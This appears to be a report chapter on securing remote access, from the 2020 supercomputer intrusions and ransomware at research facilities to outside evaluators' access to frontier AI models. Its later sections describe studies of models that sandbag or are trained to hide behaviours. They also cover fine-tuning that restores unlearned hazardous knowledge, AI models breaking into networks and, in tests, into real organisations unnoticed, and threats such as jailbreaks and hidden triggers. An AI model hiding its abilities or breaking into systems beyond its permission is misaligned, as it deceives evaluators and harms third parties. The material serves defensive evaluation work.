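*MXCuBE CyberSecurity Survey* (Olivo, 2024) compared security practices at facilities that use MXCuBE. Almost all of them limited users' access to a set time, and about half gave accounts an expiry date. Only three used multi-factor authentication for these logins: the ESRF, HZB and ANSTO, which runs the Australian Synchrotron. That count probably understates the use of multi-factor authentication, since MAX IV also requires a second factor to reach the beamline network, and Olivo noted that other facilities used it for systems such as email.

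Protection inside the facilities was weaker. All of them divided their internal networks into segments, and most put MXCuBE, the control system and the data storage in different segments. Few had firewalls between the segments, and most did not restrict what the computer running MXCuBE could send to the control system.

MXCuBE itself enforces the rule that only one user can give commands. An ordinary user can't get around it, but an intruder who took over the computer running MXCuBE might be able to send commands that the program doesn't offer. Penetration tests might show whether this is possible, but only two organisations, the ESRF and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, carried them out. Olivo listed the lack of testing as a weakness for the group to discuss.

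The answers are rough (many are "almost all" or "few cases"), but they suggest that facilities had put more effort into deciding who could enter, and when, than into limiting the damage an intruder could do.

### Keeping proof of what users did

When Laserlab-Europe, a network of laser laboratories, restarted work during the pandemic, the host laboratory's staff carried out the experiments where possible while outside users supervised by video. The network required a "strong and auditable involvement" from users, because a user could otherwise easily have sent in a sample and left the staff to do everything.

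Users had to join by video, usually every day, and take part in decisions during the experiment. The laboratories had to keep proof of this for audit, such as minutes of the video discussions in the lab book. Users also filled in a form certifying how much remote access they had received. Because both sides contributed to the record, neither could easily invent a session alone, although they could do so together.

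Minutes record that users were involved but not exactly what they did to the equipment. For that, a facility needs a log of every command and event, with the time and the person responsible, as Czarapata and colleagues recommended in 2001. An investigator could use the log to find out whether a remote user, a staff member or a software fault caused a problem.

### Checking a session

Some of the most useful precautions are simple. Before a remote experiment, ESRF's *Local Contact Guidelines for Remote Access* have staff exchange phone numbers with the users, tell the operators in the experimental hall, and put notices on the doors of the hutch and the control cabin. Anyone judging a remote session could start there and then, with the facility's permission, try the following:

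- Log in before the session starts and again after it ends. Neither attempt should reach the instrument.
- Log in from a new computer with only a password. This should fail.
- Compare the list of people with access against the people who are actually taking part.
- From inside the session, try to reach a machine that the experiment doesn't need.
- Ask two users to give commands at the same time, then ask staff to remove one of them, and time how long it takes.
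- Disconnect the user during a measurement and see what the equipment does.
- Call the support number at night and ask whether the person who answers can stop the session.
- Ask which protections would still work if an intruder controlled all the software, and when someone last tested them.
- Pick an old session and see whether the records show who did what.

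## How attackers have used remote access

In May 2020, while synchrotrons were moving their users online, intruders broke into supercomputers across Europe through ordinary remote logins. Universities and national centres run these machines for scientists who connect remotely, usually by SSH. Supercomputers resemble AI companies' training clusters more closely than beamlines do, so the intrusions are useful evidence for anyone planning to give outside evaluators remote access to those clusters.

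### The supercomputer intrusions of May 2020

Many supercomputer users log in with an SSH key instead of a password. The key consists of a public file, which the user copies to every machine they want to reach, and a private file, which they keep on their own computer. Users can protect the private file with an optional passphrase. Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, pointed out that a supercomputing centre cannot check whether they have set one, or even which computer holds the private file.

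Davenport, a mathematician, led the University of Bath's response to the attack. British researchers typically start on a university machine such as Bath's Balena, with 3,000 processor cores, and work up to the national supercomputer, which at the time was ARCHER in Edinburgh, with 120,000. The heaviest users keep accounts on as many machines as they can. SSH also stores a list of the machines each user has connected to, so an attacker who takes over an account can see which machines to try next.

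Dieter Kranzlmüller, director of the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich, said in an interview for LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020) that staff had noticed the first hacks at the beginning of the year. The shutdowns began on 11 May, when ARCHER closed its logins. The same day, the German state of Baden-Württemberg announced that five of its clusters were unavailable. bwHPC's *IT security incident* lists them as bwUniCluster 2.0, ForHLR II, JUSTUS, BinAC and Hawk. LRZ, the Jülich research centre and the Technical University in Dresden followed later that week, according to TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs*. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* reports that jobs already in ARCHER's queue kept running, but nobody could log in or submit new ones.

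Davenport's timeline shows how quickly a centre had to decide what to do. Late on 11 May, Bath's supercomputer manager, who was on paternity leave, forwarded an email about problems at ARCHER. The email had a bland subject line, and the team didn't assemble until the next afternoon. They soon found an account with onward access to Balena. That evening they saw no sign that anyone had gained administrator rights, but they blocked outgoing connections as a precaution. By the following afternoon they believed the intruders had compromised Balena, and they took it offline about 40 hours after the first email.

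Warnings did not spread well between centres. The news reached ARCHER from Jülich through the German and then the British arm of Cray, ARCHER's supplier. Some centres did not share what they knew, and Bath's emails about the incident ended up in spam folders. Bath had no plan for a security incident on its supercomputer. An AI developer and an outside evaluator could avoid some of these problems by agreeing in advance whom to call, and on which number, if either finds an intruder.

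In a statement of 21 May that Duo quoted, LRZ gave the clearest explanation of how the intruders got in. On other institutions' systems, they had taken over accounts whose private keys had no passphrase. After logging in at LRZ, they used a software flaw to gain administrator rights. Engström (2020), in *Security precautions due to recent HPC intrusions abroad*, told Swedish users that intruders with such rights had also recorded the credentials people used for outgoing SSH connections. This would explain why the attack spread so far, since intruders who got into a centre through one careless user and took control of it could then collect the credentials of careful users too.

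The security team of the European Grid Infrastructure, which links research data centres, examined two of the incidents but could not confirm how the attackers had stolen the credentials, according to WeLiveSecurity (2020). Bath put Balena back into service on 22 May without knowing which flaw the intruders had used, and in 2026 Davenport wrote that people without access to classified information still didn't know.

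The intruders' purpose is also uncertain. The grid team found software for mining the cryptocurrency Monero, and in one case the software ran only at night to avoid detection. Davenport suspected the mining might be camouflage. Kranzlmüller said mining was an unproven hypothesis. He also doubted that the intruders wanted COVID-19 research, since scientists publish such results anyway and outsiders would find the data hard to use.

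### New login rules

Almost every affected centre cancelled its users' old passwords and keys, but the centres set different requirements for new logins. ARCHER reopened on 21 May and required both a password and a passphrase-protected key. It also advised users to change any credentials they had reused on other systems, according to SecurityWeek. Göttingen's computing centre, GWDG, accepted only keys (*Disabling of SSH Login with Password on Login Servers*, 2020). The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology did not accept keys when it reopened in mid-June.

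Karlsruhe's ban on keys stopped scientists from running automated work, because a program can't easily type in a password. By August, the institute had brought keys back in two forms (KIT, 2020). People using the first kind have to enter a one-time code, at most once an hour. The second kind, a "command key", needs no code but can run only a single command, which staff have to approve first. Command keys look like a good model for AI evaluators who want to repeat a test automatically, because a thief who stole one could do little except run the same test.

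According to TU Dresden's *Security Restrictions*, the incident had spread through direct SSH access to other centres, so the university blocked SSH connections from its supercomputers to anywhere off campus. Outside users had to connect through a VPN. LRZ planned to allow logins only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., when staff could watch more closely.

VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) told users that the Flemish supercomputer centres would revoke every key, although the centres had found nothing abnormal. This was inconvenient but sensible, since a centre can't tell which of its users' keys an intruder has copied elsewhere.

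Computing centres were slower to adopt multi-factor authentication. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record British research software engineers asking on 26 May whether a second factor was "overkill" that might hold up research. They thought it a reasonable way to stop an attacker moving from one system to another, and noted that American centres already used it widely. LRZ made it compulsory only in September 2023, according to its *Linux Cluster Höchstleistungsrechner* (2023). RWTH Aachen followed in January 2024, and its IT Center's *Cluster security* (2024) still gave the attacks of May 2020 as the reason.

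### Diamond's risk table

Diamond was adding to its remote services at the time. In June 2020 Smith presented a table of nine risks from remote working, with Diamond's response to each. One risk concerned the supercomputer attacks, and Diamond had responded by calling together its incident response team, warning users and taking steps to protect its own computing cluster.

Other rows dealt with people working from home, whose computers might lack the latest updates or antivirus software. Diamond gave staff security advice and a support contact, and brought forward a more secure VPN. It expected phishing emails aimed at its COVID-19 research. The number of video conferences had grown almost a hundredfold since the start of lockdown, so Diamond began requiring passwords to keep strangers from listening in.

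The last row of the risk table described authentication as "not sufficient for remote users". Diamond responded with a project to introduce multi-factor authentication for remote access to all systems. At that point it required a second factor from administrators of its office software, while outside scientists were already controlling experiments remotely. Thorne's later account shows that the project was still incomplete in October 2023. Diamond had recognised the weakness early, but users weren't protected from it until the new login was working.

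The ESRF had similar concerns. Götz listed cyber-security among the negative effects of the move to remote work, saying it now needed higher priority. Remote users connected through a gateway that required a second password. This is weaker than a code from a phone or hardware key, because a thief who can record one password can probably record two.

### Ransomware at two research facilities

Two later attacks hit large research facilities directly. A ransomware group took control of part of the corporate network at the European Spallation Source, a neutron source near MAX IV in Lund. Such groups typically encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment to unlock them. The group got in by credential stuffing, which means trying usernames and passwords leaked from other services. In *Mitigating Cyber-Threats in remote work*, Mudingay, Forsat and Armanet (2023) linked the attack to remote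 work, which had left organisations more exposed. The measures they described included multi-factor authentication, dividing the network into security zones, and giving people access to particular applications.

On 28 March 2023, attackers who had misused an employee's credentials hit ELI Beamlines, a laser research centre near Prague, with ransomware. Ploetzeneder reported in *Cyber Attack in ELI Beamlines* that the attackers encrypted about 350 servers and workstations between one and five in the morning. Staff noticed at about half past six and began shutting the facility down within minutes. An outside response team was on site by ten.

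The attack limited the centre's operations for two weeks and caused some delays in commissioning equipment. The centre lost some administrative files, designs and simulations, but found no evidence that the attackers had taken data out. The systems that run the lasers were on separate networks, so the attack didn't directly affect them, even though detection had failed. When the centre investigated, 19 of 21 antivirus programs did not recognise the attackers' method.

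Ploetzeneder put the cost of the response and the first repairs at 260,000 euros. The centre expected to spend another 270,000 euros on medium-term measures, including multi-factor authentication and round-the-clock monitoring, and 500,000 on a long-term strategy, bringing the total to just over a million euros. Much of that was for protection the centre would have needed anyway, but the total covers only security work and not the lost research time.

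### Whose credentials, and what they opened

In all these attacks, the intruders logged in as someone the host trusted. In 2020 the weak point was often a key stored on another institution's computer, which the host could not inspect or repair. The one-time codes and time limits at BioMAX are a good defense against this kind of theft.

An organisation that evaluates models for several AI developers is much like a researcher with accounts at several supercomputers. Someone who broke into its computers might be able to get into each developer's systems. Developers therefore have a reason to ask how evaluators protect their laptops and keys, and evaluators should probably use separate machines for each developer.

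How far an intruder could go after logging in depended on how the networks were connected. Intruders used researchers' direct connections between supercomputers to move from one to the next. At ELI Beamlines, network separation kept an attack on the office systems from reaching the lasers. This is one facility's account of an attack on itself, so it can't show how often separation works, but the reason it worked is simple enough to apply elsewhere.

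### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

Attackers can get into an AI company through software it buys, even if its logins are strong. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, reported that its AI agents had found a way into the internal systems of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) described these as the sales, human resources and IT systems. The agents exploited flaws in other companies' business software that Anthropic used.

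According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which summarised Washington Post reporting, the agents accessed meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat. Cathedral argued that its findings had implications for national security.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of internal information, but said users' conversations with Claude and the company's source code and model weights were safe. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company blocked the access the same day. It had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws, and accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger.

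Both sides had something to gain from their version, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic wants customers to trust it. But they agree on the main facts: the agents got into business systems, and nobody has shown that they reached the weights. According to Anthropic, separation limited the damage here too. Even so, salaries and internal messages could help an attacker work out whom to bribe or impersonate.

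Earlier in 2026, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Tom's Hardware traced this to a breach at Mercor, a contractor that handles data for AI companies, and traced that breach to one at LiteLLM, a software supplier. As in 2020, the first breach was at an organisation that the victim did not control. Using a model without permission is less serious than copying its weights, because the developer can cut off access.

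### AI models as attackers

Cathedral's agents were AI systems, and newer models can do more. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the network's designers had reviewed its security and had not planted a way to break in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network without human help in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never compromised it.

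Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's earlier test, on a small and weakly defended network, but AISI reported that it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

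The conditions made the December test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that are meant to stop the public versions from helping with hacking.
- Nobody was defending the network. A real security team might have noticed the model and cut it off, as Anthropic did with Cathedral.
- A mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

The result therefore doesn't show that an OpenAI customer could break into a well-defended company this way. But attackers may soon have similar models that they can run without OpenAI's permission. AISI estimated that in 2025, models with downloadable weights were six to ten months behind the leading models at hacking, and the gap later narrowed. The institute cautioned that this doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

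*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC added that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses. They were faster, cheaper and more persistent, so organisations that had neglected basic precautions had less room for error. This is a good reason to use the precautions that facilities adopted after 2020, and to stop leaving them half finished for years.

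The model under evaluation can also be the intruder, unlike a protein crystal studied at a synchrotron. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Anthropic found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations without those organisations noticing. The Record reported that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside evaluator, that had left the test machines open to the internet.

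So a developer that lets an evaluator test dangerous abilities has to protect third parties from the model as well as prevent its theft. Both should know which of them is responsible for closing the internet connection, and someone should check that it is closed before the test starts. AISI has had to work on this too. It published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its own routine tests, and in October described changes to its security and the work that remained.

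### Why a synchrotron's defences may not be enough

Ploetzeneder advised other facilities to accept that they can't prevent every attack and to invest in carrying on afterwards, with reliable backups and separate networks. This is sensible for a laser centre, which can restore its files and resume work. It helps much less when an AI developer's weights are stolen, because a backup doesn't take away the thief's copy. The developer has to prevent the theft or interrupt the transfer.

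Defenders may have little time to stop an attacker from copying a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of ten gigabits a second could carry in under 15 minutes. At ELI Beamlines, at least an hour and a half passed between the attack and its discovery. Even a fast response by people is unlikely to be enough unless something automatic slows the transfer.

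AI developers have one advantage over Diamond, because suspicious transfers should be easier to spot. Diamond's instruments produced up to about 60 terabytes a day in 2020, and its users were supposed to download their results, so large transfers were normal. An evaluator who questions a model usually needs to take away only text, so a terabyte leaving during such a session would be a clear warning, provided that someone had set a limit on transfer size.

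Time limits on access are also weaker protection against an AI attacker. The VPN at BioMAX saves a login for 12 hours, more than twice as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy. BioMAX's network is different from the one in that test, and nobody has reported testing these models on it. But an AI agent may have plenty of time to explore an unfamiliar network under a limit that leaves a human intruder little, and several agents could search at once.

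Many facilities have tolerated security gaps inside their networks, such as the missing firewalls and penetration tests in Olivo's survey. This was easier when finding the gaps took a skilled person days of work. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned that attackers can now find and exploit such long-tolerated weaknesses at a scale "once unimaginable" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

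Fixing the gaps on a large cluster is hard because someone is always using it. Bath updated Balena only about once a year, because jobs could run for a week and staff had to let them finish before changing the software. Developers that train models for months have even more reason to delay updates. Bath's next supercomputer has two sets of login machines, so staff can update one while people use the other. A developer could do the same with the machines evaluators connect through, without interrupting training.

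## Deciding what an outside evaluator of an AI model needs to see

Any login a developer gives an evaluator could also let in an intruder, so it makes sense to grant only the access the evaluation needs. Synchrotron staff base access on the experiment. At MAX IV, users describe their plan in a proposal, and staff check what it requires before anyone can log in. The access given to an AI evaluator should likewise depend on the question the evaluation is meant to answer.

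An evaluator's questions can sound alike but require very different access. The evaluator can find out whether a chatbot will help a customer plan a cyberattack by asking it to. Finding out whether the model could help if someone removed its safeguards means examining a version that customers never see. Questioning the model cannot show whether the developer's account of its training data is true.

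### Three levels of access to the model

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide model access into three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model inputs and sees its outputs. This access can include much more than a customer gets. The developer may switch off the filters that screen questions and answers, or show the reasoning the model writes before it answers. It may also provide a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

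With grey-box access, the evaluator can see or adjust some of the model's internals. They may see log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next word was. They may also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples.

White-box access lets an evaluator inspect all of a model's internals, including the activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing an input, and the gradients, which show how small changes would alter the result. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model towards any goal they can define mathematically.

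Evaluators can have white-box access to a model without being handed its weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes "de facto" white-box access, in which evaluators run whatever analysis they like on the developer's servers but can't copy the model.

Researchers define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues count all fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. An agreement that promises "grey-box access" could therefore leave out a function the evaluator needs, so listing the functions by name would be safer.

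### Information, time and staff

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for the evaluation. Information covers the training data, the settings of the released product, the developer's own test results and its safety measures. It can be as little as a yes or no, as when OpenAI assured the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

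They then combine the three into access levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they suggest for minor updates and low-risk models.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are significantly more capable than the last.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result.

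AL1 and AL2 give evaluators at least 20 working days, and AL3 gives them more. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 days is also appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time an evaluator can run existing tests but will struggle to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

Charnock and colleagues judged AL2 to be feasible for developers. In January 2026, they believed that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, but they relied on public information, and many of these arrangements are private.

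A developer doesn't have to raise all three together. One that wants to keep its training methods secret could offer deeper access to the model and say less about how it was made. But more of one doesn't always make up for less of another. Even a full description of the training data may not help an evaluator find a hidden trigger in the model, and white-box access is of little use to someone who has only three days.

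Staff support is easy to leave out of an agreement. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have enough computing power, technical help with the developer's tools and quick answers to follow-up questions. Casper and colleagues note that developers may spend weeks or months finding fine-tuning settings that work. Those settings and an hour with the engineer who chose them might help an evaluator with a short deadline more than another kind of access would.

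### What black-box tests can miss

In a paper written in early 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that sending questions to a model was not enough to audit it. As far as the public knew, voluntary outside audits of the leading models had until then consisted mainly of this.

Their most general argument is that evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter. Testing can therefore show that a failure exists, but when it finds none, the evaluator may have tried the wrong inputs.

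An evaluator using black-box tests also may not be able to tell where a behaviour comes from. When a chatbot refuses to answer, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked the reply. The difference matters because a filter protects only the product it is attached to, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without it. Developers can solve this problem by switching off the filters during testing, without showing anyone the model's internals.

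Other mechanisms are harder to study from outside. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. An evaluator can compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users, but only on topics the evaluator thinks to test. With access to the activations, the evaluator could check whether the model internally distinguishes the two kinds of user at all. If it doesn't, it is unlikely to be adapting its answers in this way.

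Finally, a model may have abilities it doesn't show. Developers train models not to use harmful knowledge, but researchers had already found that fine-tuning on a few examples could make a model use it again.

Casper and colleagues acknowledged that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive with white-box ones, and that methods for interpreting a model's internals were imperfect. Some of them worked for the evaluator Apollo Research, which would benefit from more access. They argued mainly from what deeper access makes possible, and later experiments have tested how much evaluators actually gain from it.

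### How much deeper access helps

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could catch models that sandbag, or hide their abilities. The researchers came from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two did worse than they could on certain tests, and three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

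The second team first put up to 160 hours of work into reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly judging all three honest ones to be sandbagging. The probes did better than the black-box methods, but the distracting habits set off false alarms.

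The team then got up to 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

Fine-tuning was therefore much better at showing what a model could do than at showing whether it had been hiding those abilities. For many safety questions, knowing the abilities is enough, because a developer deciding how to protect a model needs to know what it can do, whatever the reason it failed to show it. Training on other kinds of task didn't work, so the evaluator needs at least one correct answer of the kind being tested, which may be hard to get when the subject is dangerous.

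*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from examining a model's internals. The researchers trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to confess to it. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58%. It was a black-box tool that had a second AI model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. On the models easiest to investigate, white-box tools raised the average success rate only from about 40% to 47%. One of them, which pushes a model's activations towards honesty, reduced the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%.

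This is good evidence that more access doesn't always give better results. It doesn't show that ordinary customer access is enough, though, because the best tool worked outside the chat format, which many chat products don't allow. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence. A better investigator might get more from the same white-box tools.

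The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because fine-tuning worked best for Taylor and colleagues, and Sheshadri and colleagues didn't let their agent fine-tune its targets. Both studies used artificial cases built on open models, so the numbers may not carry over to frontier models. Still, the results suggest that evaluators should ask for fine-tuning when they want to know what a model can do, and should not expect much from reading its internals until the tools improve.

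### Why a developer might offer less

Developers have good reasons to be careful, and the most serious is that a leak can be permanent. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to outside researchers it had vetted, but the full model, including its weights, still ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) attributes the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

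Less access than this can also give away secrets. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a real cyberattack, and a list of weaknesses in the developer's filters would help anyone trying to get past them. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

A developer could also argue that deeper tests measure the wrong thing. If customers can't fine-tune a model, a test that fine-tunes it first measures a version no customer will use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Black-box access also carries fewer risks than deeper access. Sheshadri and colleagues' results strengthen the developer's argument,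 since a developer can reasonably ask evaluators to try the best black-box tools before requesting deeper access.

Someone also has to set up the access, monitor it and answer questions, often just before a release, when the people who know the model best are busiest. Instrument scientists at European research facilities were overworked, which suggests that this work is a real burden.

I find the point about the wrong question convincing for claims about a product's ordinary behaviour, but not for claims about what the model can do.

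Weights can leak, and some developers let customers fine-tune their models. Fine-tuning also gives some warning of what better prompts might achieve. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompt-based attacks on 65 versions of a small open model from which researchers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much of that knowledge as the best of five prompt-based attacks on 64 versions, and at least as much as a private prompt-based attack by AISI on 60.

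Casper and colleagues think that technical, physical and legal safeguards could reduce the risk of leaks from auditors to about the level that developers already accept from their own employees. This is plausible for evaluators who work on the developer's servers, but nobody has measured it.

### RUSI's map of the risks

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They drew on three online workshops in late 2025 and on consultations, involving 39 experts in total from AI developers, evaluators, government and elsewhere. The report covers evaluations of closed models by companies or independent researchers. It excludes access by government regulators, who may have legal powers and secure premises that change the risks.

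Hurel and colleagues describe seven threats:

- Model theft means copying the weights, or training an imitation on large numbers of the model's answers.
- Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how the developer made the model to build a similar one.
- Model manipulation means changing the model itself, for example by adding a hidden trigger.
- A jailbreak, or safety bypass, gets an unchanged model past its safeguards.
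- Accidental exposure is a leak that nobody intended.
- Credential compromise means that someone steals an evaluator's login.
- Access persistence means that access continues after the agreed period and someone exploits it.

They treat weaponisation, the use of the model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the others. Their Access–Risk Matrix then rates how much each type of access contributes to each threat. These are the ratings for asking the model questions, reading its internals and changing them:

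| Threat | Queries | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
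| Access persistence | Medium | Not applicable | High |

"High" means that the access is a main way of carrying out the attack, which would be much harder without it. It doesn't mean that the attack is likely. Queries are rated high for jailbreaks because people jailbreak a model by sending it queries, and an evaluator testing the safeguards is supposed to attempt this. They are rated medium for theft because someone could use the model's answers to train an imitation, but that takes a great many queries.

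Reading a model's internals is rated high-risk for theft and accidental exposure, because someone who can read all the weights may be able to copy them, and a careless evaluator could leave them in badly configured storage. Knowledge of the internals can also help an attacker design a jailbreak, although this is rated as a smaller contribution to risk.

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access because an attacker could use it to tamper with the model's behaviour directly. Unlike a jailbreak, which ends with the session, a hidden trigger or a missing safeguard stays in the model and affects everyone who uses it afterwards. If the attacker's access also outlasts the evaluation, they can keep making changes.

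This ranking may not suit every developer. By the same ratings, one that worries mainly about theft should be more careful about reading than about changing. The danger of lasting changes also depends on which copy the evaluator works on. Diamond has only one accelerator, so its staff had to restrict who could change the settings. An AI developer can give the evaluator a separate copy of the model and delete it afterwards, so tampering with it would not affect customers. The developer would still have to prevent misuse or theft of the copy while it existed.

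The report describes its ratings as "merely indicative" and likely to change with context. They are expert judgements, and most of the report's real-world examples didn't happen during outside evaluations. The matrix is probably more useful as a list of things to discuss before granting access than as a scoring tool. The report also suggests controls for each threat, such as logins that expire automatically.

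### An example: checking whether dangerous knowledge is gone

Suppose a developer says it has removed hazardous biological knowledge from a model, and an outside evaluator has to check. The evaluator should first ask the developer what "removed" means, a question that requires no access to the model. The developer may have filtered the subject out of the training data, so that the model never learned it. It may have used unlearning, which is further training meant to erase something the model already knows. Or it may only have taught the model to refuse, in which case the knowledge is still there.

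Evaluators can test the model with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to bioweapons but harmless on its own. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

Che and colleagues showed that testing a model only through queries can miss knowledge it still has. Llama 3 8B scored 70% originally and 26% after the most successful of eight unlearning methods. The best prompt-based attack raised the score only to 28%, so an evaluator who could only send queries would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But the best attack that altered the model itself brought the score back to 66%.

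The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, each of which is one round of adjustments to the weights. For six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 percentage points. Only one method resisted the attacks well, and it had damaged the model so badly that the model often had difficulty producing fluent text.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model new knowledge, so the evaluator has to determine whether the model recovered old knowledge or learned it afresh. How quickly the knowledge appears is a useful clue. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had filtered out the relevant biology. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. A model that recovers the knowledge in 16 steps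 almost certainly still had most of it.

Actively suppressing knowledge during training, in addition to filtering the data, may protect a model better than filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did both for medical knowledge. Their model, with a billion weights, needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one protected by filtering alone. These are all small language models, and a frontier model might relearn a subject faster. Before *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) took up the question, no one had tested how well filtering resists tampering in models trained on DNA or protein sequences.

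Each level of access could therefore settle something different:

- **Black-box access** to a helpful-only version, with the filters off, could prove the claim false if the model answered well. It could not prove the claim true. It could also show whether the model can use dangerous information that someone pastes into the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could.
- **Grey-box access** with fine-tuning could show whether the knowledge comes back quickly. It could not rule out that a different attack would succeed.
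- **White-box access** would let the evaluator look for traces of the knowledge in the activations and try more specialised attacks. It could not prove that the knowledge is absent either, since a probe that finds nothing may simply be a poor probe.

The evaluator should start with black-box access. If the model answers well, the claim is false and there is no reason to ask for more access. If it scores close to 25%, the next step is fine-tuning, but the evaluator doesn't have to see the weights or do the training in person. They could send the developer their examples and settings, have it fine-tune a temporary copy, and then question that copy. This resembles the request queue at Diamond's VMXi beamline, where users say what they want measured and never touch the controls.

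The evaluator would have to trust that the developer ran the training. One check is to include some harmless invented facts among the training examples and test whether the model has learned them. It would also help to run the same training on a model that never learned the biology, if the developer has one, to see how fast a model improves when it starts without that knowledge.

The developer should also say whether customers will get a compressed version of the model, which is cheaper to run. According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), existing unlearning methods fail when a model is compressed to four bits per weight. If the developer prepares a compressed copy, the evaluator can test it with ordinary queries.

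If the developer relied on filtering, the evaluator also needs to know how the filter worked. Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as a high risk for capability reconstruction, because the data can show a competitor how to build the model. The evaluator could avoid most of this risk by sending the developer test documents and asking which ones the filter would have removed. Full white-box access would be worth considering only if the results were still unclear, for example if the knowledge came back more slowly than after unlearning but faster than in a model that had never learned it.

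## Building a secure remote session on an AI model

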